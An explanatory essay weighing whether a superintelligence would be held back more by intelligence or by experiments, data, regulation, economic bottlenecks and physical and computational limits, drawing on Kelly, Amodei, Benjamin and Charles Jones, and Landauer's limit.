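# Would a superintelligence be limited by intelligence or by physical and organisational constraints?

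## The question and the two extreme answers

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. No such system exists yet, and people who expect one disagree about what it would do in its first years. Some think it would remake medicine and industry within days or weeks. Others think it would spend most of its time waiting for experiments, factory construction and official approval. Much of the disagreement is about how much a shortage of intelligence, as opposed to other constraints, slows progress today.

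Suppose, for example, that we already had the chemical structure of a drug that cures a common cancer with no side effects. The structure alone would not help any patient. A chemist would have to find a way to make the molecule, and a factory would have to produce it pure and in quantity. Researchers would have to test it on cells, then animals, then people, because nobody would know beforehand that it was safe and effective. Then a regulator would have to approve it, someone would have to pay for it, and a doctor would have to prescribe it.

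In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and human ones often take years. But he also explains why a perfect drug would get through testing faster than an ordinary one. Much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to tell so small a benefit from chance, while a large benefit shows up in a small group. The mRNA vaccines for COVID won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. So a better design shortens some of the later steps, though they still have to be carried out. It can't shorten all of them, because directly observing whether a drug still protects people after ten years takes ten years.

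### Terms

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. Once the drug's design is finished, design talent is no longer the bottleneck, and a thousand more brilliant designers would hardly speed up the cure. Two inputs are complements when each needs the other to be useful, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Amodei's example of complements is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. When the planes run out, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. A pilot and a good autopilot are closer to substitutes.

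The marginal returns to intelligence are how much more gets achieved when intelligence rises a little and everything else stays the same. Amodei coined the phrase, modelling it on economists' marginal returns to labour, land or capital. Low marginal returns to pilots mean that one more pilot adds little while the number of planes is fixed, even though no plane would fly without pilots. But the number of planes could grow if some of the new recruits know how to build them. Much of the argument over superintelligence is about whether it would be like the extra pilot, limited by the planes available, or like the recruit who can build more.

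Bottlenecks also affect different kinds of superintelligence differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together and does best on jobs that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. The post illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one.

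Speed loses much of this advantage in the physical world. A mind running ten million times faster than a human one would live through about 27,000 years while a cell culture grew for a day. A collective could grow many cultures at once, but each would still take a day. A mind of higher quality might need fewer cultures, because it might see in the first result what a lesser mind would see only in the fifth. Bostrom thinks any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter most early on.

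This is all less remote than when Bostrom wrote. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the testing organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their rate before October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR credited most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR found some abilities still growing exponentially that month, but that models had also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest.

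### "Thinkism" and a reply

The case for a fast transformation starts from the claim that human intelligence has limited the pace of progress. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, called human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". On this view, every invention and theory has depended on human thought, so greater intelligence would speed up progress. Bostrom described a scenario in which an AI that keeps improving itself reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours, and he expected such a system to develop medical nanotechnology, molecular manufacturing and much else "quickly". The difficulty is that the weeks or hours apply only to the growth of the AI's intelligence, and he gave no figure for the technologies.

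Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, had already attacked the idea in late 2008 in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. He accepted that people would probably build a machine smarter than themselves, very possibly before 2045. But if one appeared on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, he thought "not much" would happen the next day. He contrasted this with a scenario from the believers, in which the AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few more, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that synthesise peptides. Two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

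Kelly objected that this confuses intelligence with work, and he called the belief that thinking alone solves problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody yet has the data to explain how a cell ages, so even the cleverest reader couldn't work out the explanation from the existing literature. Getting that data requires experiments on living things, which take time because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help less than they seem to, because someone has to check them against the real process, which runs at its own pace. Kelly expected a superhuman AI to speed up science, and hoped it would do so significantly, but he ruled out instant results.

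One step of the scenario he mocked has since more or less happened. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and Amodei counts it as proof of principle that AI can beat decades of careful physics modelling. The scenario also had a courier delivering a self-assembling machine two days later, which did not happen, so both sides can cite AlphaFold in their favour.

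*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, splits his argument into two questions: how much data a mind needs to reach a given conclusion, and whether experiments can run faster than humans are used to.

The reply's best evidence on data is inventions that people could have made long before they did. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight came in 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device of about thirty bronze gears from around 100 BC, had no equal in complexity for more than 1,400 years. These cases are decent evidence that smarter people would have got more out of the facts they had, though the reply concedes that the ancient world may have lacked something besides ingenuity, such as a large and stable enough civilisation. The reply's other example is weaker. In one study, half the respondents recognised Napoleon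 in a portrait of six by seven pixels, about 168 bits of information. But those people had looked at faces all their lives and must have seen Napoleon's before, so they needed very little new data.

The reply proposes four remedies for slow experiments: run them faster, run them more efficiently, run them in parallel, and choose better ones. Some of this is already ordinary practice. For example, the reply describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. It also cites the Second World War, when, by its account, radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers were produced in six years. It puts this at three or four times the pre-war pace, but presents that figure as a guess. The external processes that Kelly describes as slow can evidently be sped up a lot. However, the reply lists military spending as the first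 cause of the wartime progress, so the episode is better evidence that money and urgency speed up research than that intelligence does.

Kelly and his critic are partly arguing about different things. The time a line of research takes is roughly the number of successive rounds of experiments multiplied by the length of a round. Choosing better experiments reduces the number of rounds, and so does testing a thousand hypotheses in parallel. Kelly's cell sets the length of a round, and the critic says little about that beyond suggesting that it should be possible to build chemical networks that mimic a cell and run faster. Suppose a treatment for ageing needs twenty rounds of two years each, and a superintelligence reduces the twenty to three. The research would then take six years instead of forty. Kelly would be right that not much happened the next day, but he would still have been wrong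 to tell his readers that they could relax.

The reply also compares humans with squirrels, which have no notion of most of what we do, and suggests that human "calendar time" might mean as little to a superintelligence as squirrel time means to us. This goes too far as it stands, because a person who wants a full-grown oak has to wait as long as a squirrel does, though a person who only wants a roof can avoid the wait by using another material.

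### Amodei's five limiting factors

That last possibility is at the centre of Amodei's essay. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 he thought such systems might arrive within one to two years. He sells AI, so his optimism should be treated with some caution. But he rejects the idea that these geniuses would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and conducting experiments take time. He also rejects the opposite idea, that data and social factors already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, though he doubts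 that either fully holds the view.

Between the extremes he puts a list of five things that limit intelligence or have to accompany it. He calls the list a guess.

The first constraint is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and conversations with people all run at their own pace, and in science one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. The second constraint is the need for data. Amodei's example, like Kelly's, is the collider. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. But unlike Kelly, Amodei adds that superintelligent physicists might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

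The third factor is intrinsic complexity. In chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially, so even a vast increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead. The fourth is constraints from humans, by which Amodei means laws, habits, the behaviour of governments and the wish not to hurt anyone. He thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, though all of them work well technically. The last factor is physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

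Amodei then separates the short run from the long run. A constraint that is fixed this year may loosen over ten years, because people can use intelligence to work on the constraint itself. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. They might build an instrument they lack, improve the clinical trial system, or make the science good enough that trials become smaller and cheaper. In his view, other factors limit intelligence heavily at first, and over time it "routes around" them, though some never disappear completely and physical laws stay fixed. He thinks the most important question is how fast this happens and in what order.

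The picture is sensible but loose. He offers a forecast for biology, but no general rule for how fast a constraint softens. Ways around a constraint also have bottlenecks. Building a bigger accelerator replaces a shortage of data with other constraints on the list, because the project needs time for the concrete to set and a supply of magnets.

A sharper disagreement is about how intelligent the AI would be. Amodei's geniuses are only at the lower edge of superintelligence, and a much more capable system might find ways around the constraints that they would miss. Amodei expects AI to keep improving itself, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine, because the same five factors would limit the smarter system too. That holds if the ability to find ways around the constraints levels off as intelligence rises, which he doesn't show and his critics can't easily disprove.

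### Three questions about any limit

Disputes about these limits often run together three questions that have separate answers.

The speed of light permanently limits what anyone can achieve, and chaos probably does too, at least for long-range prediction. Very little else on Amodei's list clearly sets a permanent limit.

Most of the familiar constraints, including the cell culture, the accelerator and the factory that has to make the drug, only slow progress down. A delay can matter enormously without limiting what can eventually be achieved, but the two are easy to confuse. Kelly argues that discoveries take calendar time, then concludes in his closing lines that the Singularity will be "always 'near' but never arriving", which doesn't follow. *Think Twice* makes the opposite mistake. It argues, reasonably, that a lesser mind can't set definite limits on a greater one except perhaps by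 appeal to physics, but it then assumes that superintelligent scientists will quickly overcome the remaining obstacles, when doing so could still take thirty years.

Amodei's fourth factor may bind only those who obey laws and need other people's consent. He partly raises this point himself when he writes that an aligned AI, meaning one that shares the aims of the people it serves, would not want to break laws or harm people to get its results, and that an unaligned one is a separate discussion. Unlike the speed of light, the fourth factor therefore restrains only some actors.

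Real constraints can combine these. A company that wants to sell the perfect drug lawfully must run a trial. Anyone who wants to know whether the drug is safe must wait for years of follow-up, whether or not they obey the law. Someone who didn't care whether the drug was safe could skip both the trial and the follow-up.

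## What more intelligence adds when other inputs stay fixed

A programmer can usually speed up only part of a program. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the gain for the program as a whole. If the part takes up a fraction p of the original running time and now runs s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new running time as a fraction of the old one. Raising s shrinks p/s towards zero but leaves 1 − p unchanged.

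The arithmetic is the same for any job whose steps follow one another. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which the researchers spend 60 thinking and 40 waiting for an experiment to finish. A mind ten times as fast would do its part in six days, so the project would take 46 days, a speed-up of about 2.2. A mind a thousand times as fast would still need a little over 40 days, and no increase in thinking speed could raise the speed-up above 2.5. The first tenfold gain saves 54 days, and all further gains together save at most six. After that first gain, halving the length of the experiment would save 20 days, more than any further increase in thinking speed could.

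Amdahl's law assumes the slow steps stay the same, but a real laboratory can often spend more on them, for example by hiring another technician, and can sometimes use a different input instead. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If planes become 1 per cent more expensive relative to pilots, and an air force responds by using 0.5 per cent fewer planes per pilot, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed raises output only to a finite limit. There is no such limit when it is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, or when it is exactly 1, though in that last case each addition helps less than the one before.

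### Benjamin Jones's model of research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model that applies this to science and technology. He divides research into tasks, such as designing a study, running it and analysing the results. If r is the output at one task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

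The bottleneck parameter θ determines what kind of average this is. It is the ordinary average at θ = 1, the geometric mean at θ = 0 and the harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values, at θ = −1. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one increases to 100, the ordinary average rises to 50.5 and the geometric mean to 10, but the harmonic mean rises only to 1.98. The harmonic mean could not exceed 2 however productive that task became. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means an elasticity of 0.5.

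In the model, people can do every task and machines can do a fraction of them, called the automation share. "Machines" includes centrifuges, telescopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine wherever one produces more output per dollar than a person. It divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

If machines become slightly more productive at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress rises by the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. American and OECD statistics put labour at about two thirds of that spending, so Jones usually takes the machine share as one third. The marginal return to intelligence is then about a third of a per cent for each 1 per cent improvement, and it falls as the machines get better.

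For very large improvements there is a ceiling. Write m for the machine share of spending, and let b = θ/(θ − 1). If machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks, the rate of progress rises by a multiple of

(1 − m)^(−1/b)

With θ = −1, b is one half and the exponent is −2. With m = 1/3, the ceiling is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. The laboratory can get most of this gain without infinitely good machines, because the model gives a multiple of about 2.04 when machines become a hundred times better.

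Amdahl's law gives only 1.5 for the same case, since removing a third of the work leaves two thirds. Jones points out that Amdahl's law also combines speeds by a harmonic mean, which is the case θ = −1. The results differ because the laboratory can also move money between tasks. Once machines are infinitely productive, their tasks cost almost nothing, so the laboratory can move a third of its money to the tasks that people still do. Those tasks then get 1.5 times as much money and go 1.5 times as fast. Multiplying this by the 1.5 from Amdahl's law gives 2.25.

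A good part of the gain therefore depends on buying more of the slow work. Jones assumes that hiring more researchers would not raise their wages, which he thinks is a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3 per cent of the economy. But specialists are scarce, and if every laboratory tried to hire more biologists at once, some of the money would go to raising biologists' pay. If the number of researchers could not grow at all, the gain would fall back to 1.5. Extra money would also not help much where the slow task is a ten-year follow-up of patients.

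The figure of 2.25 also overstates AI's effect, because it is calculated as if better AI improved all of a laboratory's machines, materials and buildings, when a cleverer AI does not, for example, make a centrifuge spin faster. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at those, the ceiling drops to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

### Taking over human tasks

Progress can speed up much more when AI also takes over work that people do now. Let ρ be the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do. With infinitely productive machines, the rate of progress rises by a factor of (ρ(1 − m))^(−1/b). If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and the rate can rise at most fourfold. If it takes over 90 per cent, ρ is 0.1 and the limit is 225-fold.

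The table gives these ceilings for θ = −1 and for the weaker bottlenecks of θ = −1/2, assuming machines initially account for a third of spending. Jones calculates the θ = −1 figures for every row except the half-automated one, and the remaining figures follow from his formulas.

| What infinitely productive AI does | Ceiling at θ = −1 | Ceiling at θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine tasks | 1.44 | 1.73 |
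| All of today's machine tasks | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 4 | 8 |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 9 | 27 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 225 | 3,375 |

The ceiling rises steeply as θ approaches zero. At θ = −0.1, the multiple in the second row would be about 86. At θ = 0 there is no ceiling, but returns still diminish. For example, with a machine share of one third, machines that are a thousand times as productive make progress ten times as fast.

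Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster. At θ = −1, no AI can do this until machines have taken over roughly half of the human tasks. If machines do 60 per cent of those tasks, they must be about a hundred times as productive as today's machines, and at 80 per cent about ten times. He concludes that Amodei's country of geniuses would not be transformative by this definition if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer.

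A superintelligence belongs near the bottom of the table in any field where the tasks people do are mostly cognitive. Jones agrees for pure mathematics and software design, where he thinks it could multiply progress enormously. He expects much less in drug development or particle physics, because experiments are a large share of the tasks there.

His formulas support that caution even when AI replaces nearly all the researchers. The 225 assumes that telescopes and accelerators also become infinitely productive. If half of the machine spending goes on equipment that AI can't improve, as in the 1.44 case, the 225 shrinks to about 18. Replacing every human researcher would raise it only to 36. So full automation removes the ceiling only if AI can also overcome the limits of the equipment, perhaps by designing better instruments or finding ways to do without them. The model doesn't cover either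 possibility.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Nearly everything above depends on the value of θ, for which Jones relies mainly on a study he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor published in 2019. They used a production function like the one above and estimated which θ best fitted how results varied with the inputs in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimate was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1.

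It is impressive that the sign is the same in hundreds of fields, but the inputs that varied were people, not machines. Jones says that the same analytic principles apply, which is true of the method, but the number may not carry over. A weak colleague may hold up a team because the others have to correct his mistakes. A laboratory with a brilliant AI and a slow experiment can run fewer experiments or simulate part of one, but it could also have fewer options than the team if the experiment is the only source of the data. Half the fields also lie above the median of −1, in the range where small differences in θ move the ceiling a lot.

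Jones's second argument does concern machines. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute. Economics has not sped up by anything like that factor, which he takes as a strong sign that θ is low. He makes a similar point about AlphaFold, which has hugely improved one important task in drug design without making the whole process much faster.

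The history of computing is evidence against θ close to 1, but it doesn't easily distinguish θ = −1 from θ = 0 unless calculation used to be a large part of the work. Suppose calculation accounts for 2 per cent of a field's spending and becomes a billion times cheaper. The model predicts that progress speeds up by 4 per cent at θ = −1 and by about 50 per cent at θ = 0, where there is no ceiling on the speed-up. Even a 50 per cent gain would be hard to notice if it were spread over half a century, especially if the remaining problems were getting harder in the meantime.

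In a published comment on the model, the economist Bronwyn Hall (2025) discusses particle physics, where computing mattered a great deal. As Jones reports her argument, computers transformed key tasks in the field, but people still perform a large share of the important ones, and new tools can create new tasks for people. Those new tasks would keep the automation share down even as machines take over more of the old work.

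### From research to the economy

Faster research in one field speeds up the whole economy by less than it speeds up that field. People need food, housing, transport and medical care together, so a tenfold improvement in one is worth less if the others don't improve. If two equally important industries combine by a harmonic mean and one becomes ten times as productive, the combined figure rises by a factor of 1.8, compared with 5.5 for a simple average. Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow fields then hold back the economy. He notes that health has the same structure, because a patient cured of cancer can still die of heart disease.

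Even a modest acceleration in growth can make a large difference over time. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year with growth of 2.6 per cent, roughly the rate a 1.44-fold acceleration would give. After 150 years, people would be about fifty times as rich as today at the faster rate, and about fifteen times as rich at the slower one.

That comparison assumes the acceleration lasts, but the multiples in the table apply only at the moment when the AI improves. Suppose an index of some technology stands at 100, and research adds 2 points a year whatever the index's level. AI that makes progress 2.25 times as fast raises this to 4.5 points, so growth jumps from 2 to 4.5 per cent. After about 28 years the index reaches 225, and 4.5 points is only 2 per cent of that. Growth is then back to its original rate, unless the AI has improved again or the research budget has grown.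 Jones thinks real technologies behave somewhat like this, and cites evidence on economic growth as a whole and on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. An AI that kept taking over more tasks would produce a series of such jumps, but their timing can't be predicted from the model.

### Physical work as the fixed input

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that the bottleneck is in the physical world. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where work can be done remotely, and a physical sector, where work needs an effector, which is anything that acts physically on the world, such as an arm or an excavator. Surgery and classroom teaching take a lot of thought, but they count as physical because someone has to be in the room.

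If P is the output of the physical sector and I that of the intelligence sector, total output is

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight of the physical sector. The exponent ρ does the same job here as θ does in the research model (it has nothing to do with the ρ for human tasks above). When the sectors are complements, ρ is negative, so I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows. What remains is τ^(1/ρ) × P, a fixed multiple of physical output. Past that point another doubling of AI adds almost nothing, and only more physical work or equipment raises output. When the sectors are substitutes, ρ is positive, I^ρ keeps growing and there is no plateau.

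The idea behind the formula is that intelligence makes effectors less wasteful, until there is no waste left to remove. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives the example of a baseball batter, who does better if he can predict the ball's path more accurately, but could not hit a ball out of his reach even with an infinitely clever brain.

If effectors stay the same, it is hard to dispute that the gains from more intelligence eventually level off, but the level they reach is less certain. Kording and Marinescu found no direct measurement of the elasticity of substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors, so they borrowed a figure of 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reasoned that capital is more like the physical input and labour more like intelligence. They set the physical weight at 0.2 to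 illustrate a path in which wages first rise and then fall.

With those numbers, an economy that starts with equal outputs from the two sectors could grow about elevenfold before more intelligence stopped raising output. Kording and Marinescu also try elasticities from 0.5 to 0.9, and the ceiling in their formula rises from five times the starting output at 0.5 to about two million times at 0.9. So if the two sectors are complements, output must plateau, but the plateau can be too high to ever reach.

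They offer some evidence that the plateau is low, including studies of people with very high IQs. The most relevant evidence is that information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, while the price of computation was halving roughly every two years. Saturation could explain this, but so could slow adoption or the narrow range of intellectual work that computers could do. A superintelligence would not have that last limitation.

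The formula also holds P fixed, or nearly so. Workers who lose their jobs to AI can move into physical work, which raises P a little. A superintelligence that could design and run better robots would raise it much more. Kording and Marinescu doubt that this would happen quickly, because robot prices have fallen much more slowly than the price of AI. If they are wrong, the ceiling rises with the stock of robots.

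### Weak links in economic growth

Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, lower than either of the models above. They argue that estimates for capital and labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, are too high for single tasks because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. In Benjamin Jones's formula for research, an elasticity of 0.3 would lower the ceiling from 2.25 to about 1.8, and the figure of 225 to about 48.

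They also have a better test of machines than the matrix example. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper. In the American private sector, the share of income going to information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom, but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computers are now everywhere. An elasticity of substitution below 1 predicts this decline. However, the evidence comes from the computers of the past 25 years, which could do few tasks without a person.

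Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87 per cent of American productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved as they did but had never taken over any new tasks. Productivity here means output beyond what more capital and labour explain. Benjamin Jones also concluded, from theory, that spreading machines to more tasks matters more than improving them at the tasks they already do. The 87 per cent figure deserves some caution, because Jones and Tonetti measured which tasks firms had automated each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic", and the draft carries a warning that its numbers may change.

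In one economic model of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, which can't literally happen. Even in this extreme case, the explosion takes more than thirty years, because machines must first take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest of production.

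Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This describes today's software well but is a poor guide to a superintelligence, because choosing a hypothesis is a cognitive task, which a superintelligence would, almost by definition, do better than people.

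Critics have mostly disputed the assumed pace of automation rather than the idea of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones, finds much of his reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The fastest scenario in Jones's paper with Tonetti reaches 13 per cent by then. The post attributes the gap to automation coming earlier than Jones is willing to consider. An economist who assumes an elasticity of 0.3 could accept the 30 per cent forecast if they also expected machines to do nearly everything by 2040.

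Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the model's structure. New ideas in the model improve productivity on all tasks in the same general way, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever is holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent an AI that improves itself. Its relationships are estimated from decades of data, but AI may change them, for instance by helping scientists combine earlier work.

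The objection about aiming research is the strongest of these. But some tasks are bottlenecks because people have tried for decades to speed them up and failed, and a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is vastly easier than building models that include them.

A related weakness is the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as something people have always had to do, such as tilling the soil, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In their model, inventions change how people do a task but never remove it. They explored a version with new products and tasks but set it aside because it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

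The simplification matters more for a superintelligence, which may be best at avoiding tasks altogether. In Benjamin Jones's formula, eliminating a task has the same effect as giving it to an infinitely productive machine. If better theory eliminated a quarter of the research tasks still done by humans, the ceiling at θ = −1 would rise from 2.25 to 4. New tasks would lower it again, as they apparently did in particle physics.

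## Limits set by physics, computation and chaos

The ceilings in economic models depend on which tasks machines can do, so better technology can raise them. Physics and mathematics set other limits that would hold for any mind, however intelligent. Some of these limits are so far off that they would hardly matter to the first superintelligence, but others already restrict what people can predict.

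### Signal delay and the energy cost of computing

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres in a second. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, so a message takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. People barely notice that delay, but to a mind running ten million times faster than a human one, it would feel like nearly 12 days, and the reply would take another 12. Even a signal crossing a data centre 200 metres wide would seem to take ten seconds.

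A mind that fast would have to be small, or consist of many parts that mostly think separately. The restriction is much milder for Amodei's slower geniuses, who would experience a signal's round trip to the far side of the world as 2 to 20 seconds. Signals in a human brain are also far slower than a machine's, travelling at only about 100 metres per second in even the fastest nerve fibres, so a machine could spread over some 300 kilometres without having longer internal delays than a brain.

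Computing also has a minimum energy cost. When a computer erases a bit, a memory cell that held either 0 or 1 ends up in the same state whichever it held. Thermodynamics doesn't let the lost disorder vanish, so the cell must pass it to its surroundings as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that the minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Cooling the computer lowers the figure, but the refrigerator then uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

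One joule can therefore power at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, assumes ten erasures for each low-precision arithmetic operation, so the maximum is 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. It estimates that present chips perform about 10^13, which means they could become roughly three million times more efficient. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, estimates that CMOS, the standard way of making processors, falls far short of that and could become only 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Efficiency has grown a quadrillionfold since ENIAC, a 1946 computer, so the remaining gain from CMOS is small by comparison.

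Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information, so a reversible computer, which could run each step backwards, might go below it. But *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that perfect reversibility is impossible and the designs are complicated, so reversible computing would help much less on Earth than in space, where energy is expensive and heat is a problem.

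The computing power available to AI also depends on the number of chips and how well software uses them. Forethought combines all these factors in a measure called effective compute, and estimates how far each could grow from today's level.

| Source of growth | Estimated room | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 | Comparison with the computation a human brain does while learning |
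| More efficient chips | 10^6 | Landauer's limit, without reversible computing |
| More chips, powered on Earth | 10^5 | AI takes 100 times its present share of electricity, and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold |
| More chips, powered from space | a further 10^9 | Solar panels capture the sun's entire output |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, roughly estimate how much further AI could improve. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. If that continued, more efficient chips would allow two more such jumps and better software another four.

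The software figure is the least certain. It rests on an assumption that AI at the level of the best humans will at first need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, and on a guess that software could close that gap and then beat the brain by another factor of ten million. The chip figure rests on firmer physics, and it leaves plenty of room for improvement by itself. The time needed to build chips would hold back a superintelligence long before it came near Landauer's limit.

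### Problems too large to solve exactly

The computation needed to solve some problems grows so fast with their size that no realistic amount of hardware can keep up. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 routes to choose from, and adding one more city multiplies that by 20. Clever methods avoid checking every route, but every known method that guarantees the shortest route for any set of cities has a worst-case running time that grows exponentially with the number of cities.

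Computer scientists call this problem NP-hard. Most of them believe, though nobody has proved, that no fast method solves every case of such a problem. If they are right, a superintelligence can't have one either, as *10 quick takes about AGI* acknowledges. The post adds that this limit applies only to methods that work on every possible case, and concludes that complexity theory gives no practical bound on what AI can do.

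The band gap of a semiconductor, the range of energies its electrons can't have, determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, anyone can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known for a century. But the electrons all repel one another, so the calculation can't treat them one at a time and needs a number for every combination of their positions.

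If we divide space into ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions and two electrons have a million combinations. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons and therefore 10^84 combinations. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write the answer down. Faster computers hardly help, because each extra electron multiplies the work by a thousand. All the hardware improvements in Forethought's table, including capturing all the sun's energy, would let this method handle six more electrons.

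So physicists solve easier equations. The local-density approximation replaces all those combinations with the average density of the electrons, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method called GW has a running time that grows with the fourth power. If both methods took the same time per step, and the first took a minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, GW would take 100 minutes. For 1,000 electrons, the local-density approximation would take about 17 hours and GW about two years. For 10,000, the local-density approximation would take about two years and GW about 19,000 years.

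The method that takes less computation often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. Van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev reported in 2006 that a full version of GW did much better, but was still off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. An error of 10 per cent is enough to predict that a green LED will emit orange light.

A superintelligence might find a far better approximation, or it might discover that none exists that needs only a reasonable amount of computation. How accurate a method can be with a given amount of computation is a mathematical fact that intelligence can't change. Quantum computers might avoid this difficulty for some materials, because they can represent combinations of positions directly.

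People have often used complexity to argue that AI will be less powerful than its believers expect. Ramez Naam made this argument years ago, using chemistry and protein folding as examples. More recently, in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) proposed judging what AI can and can't do by computational hardness, as a more reliable basis than intuitions about intelligence.

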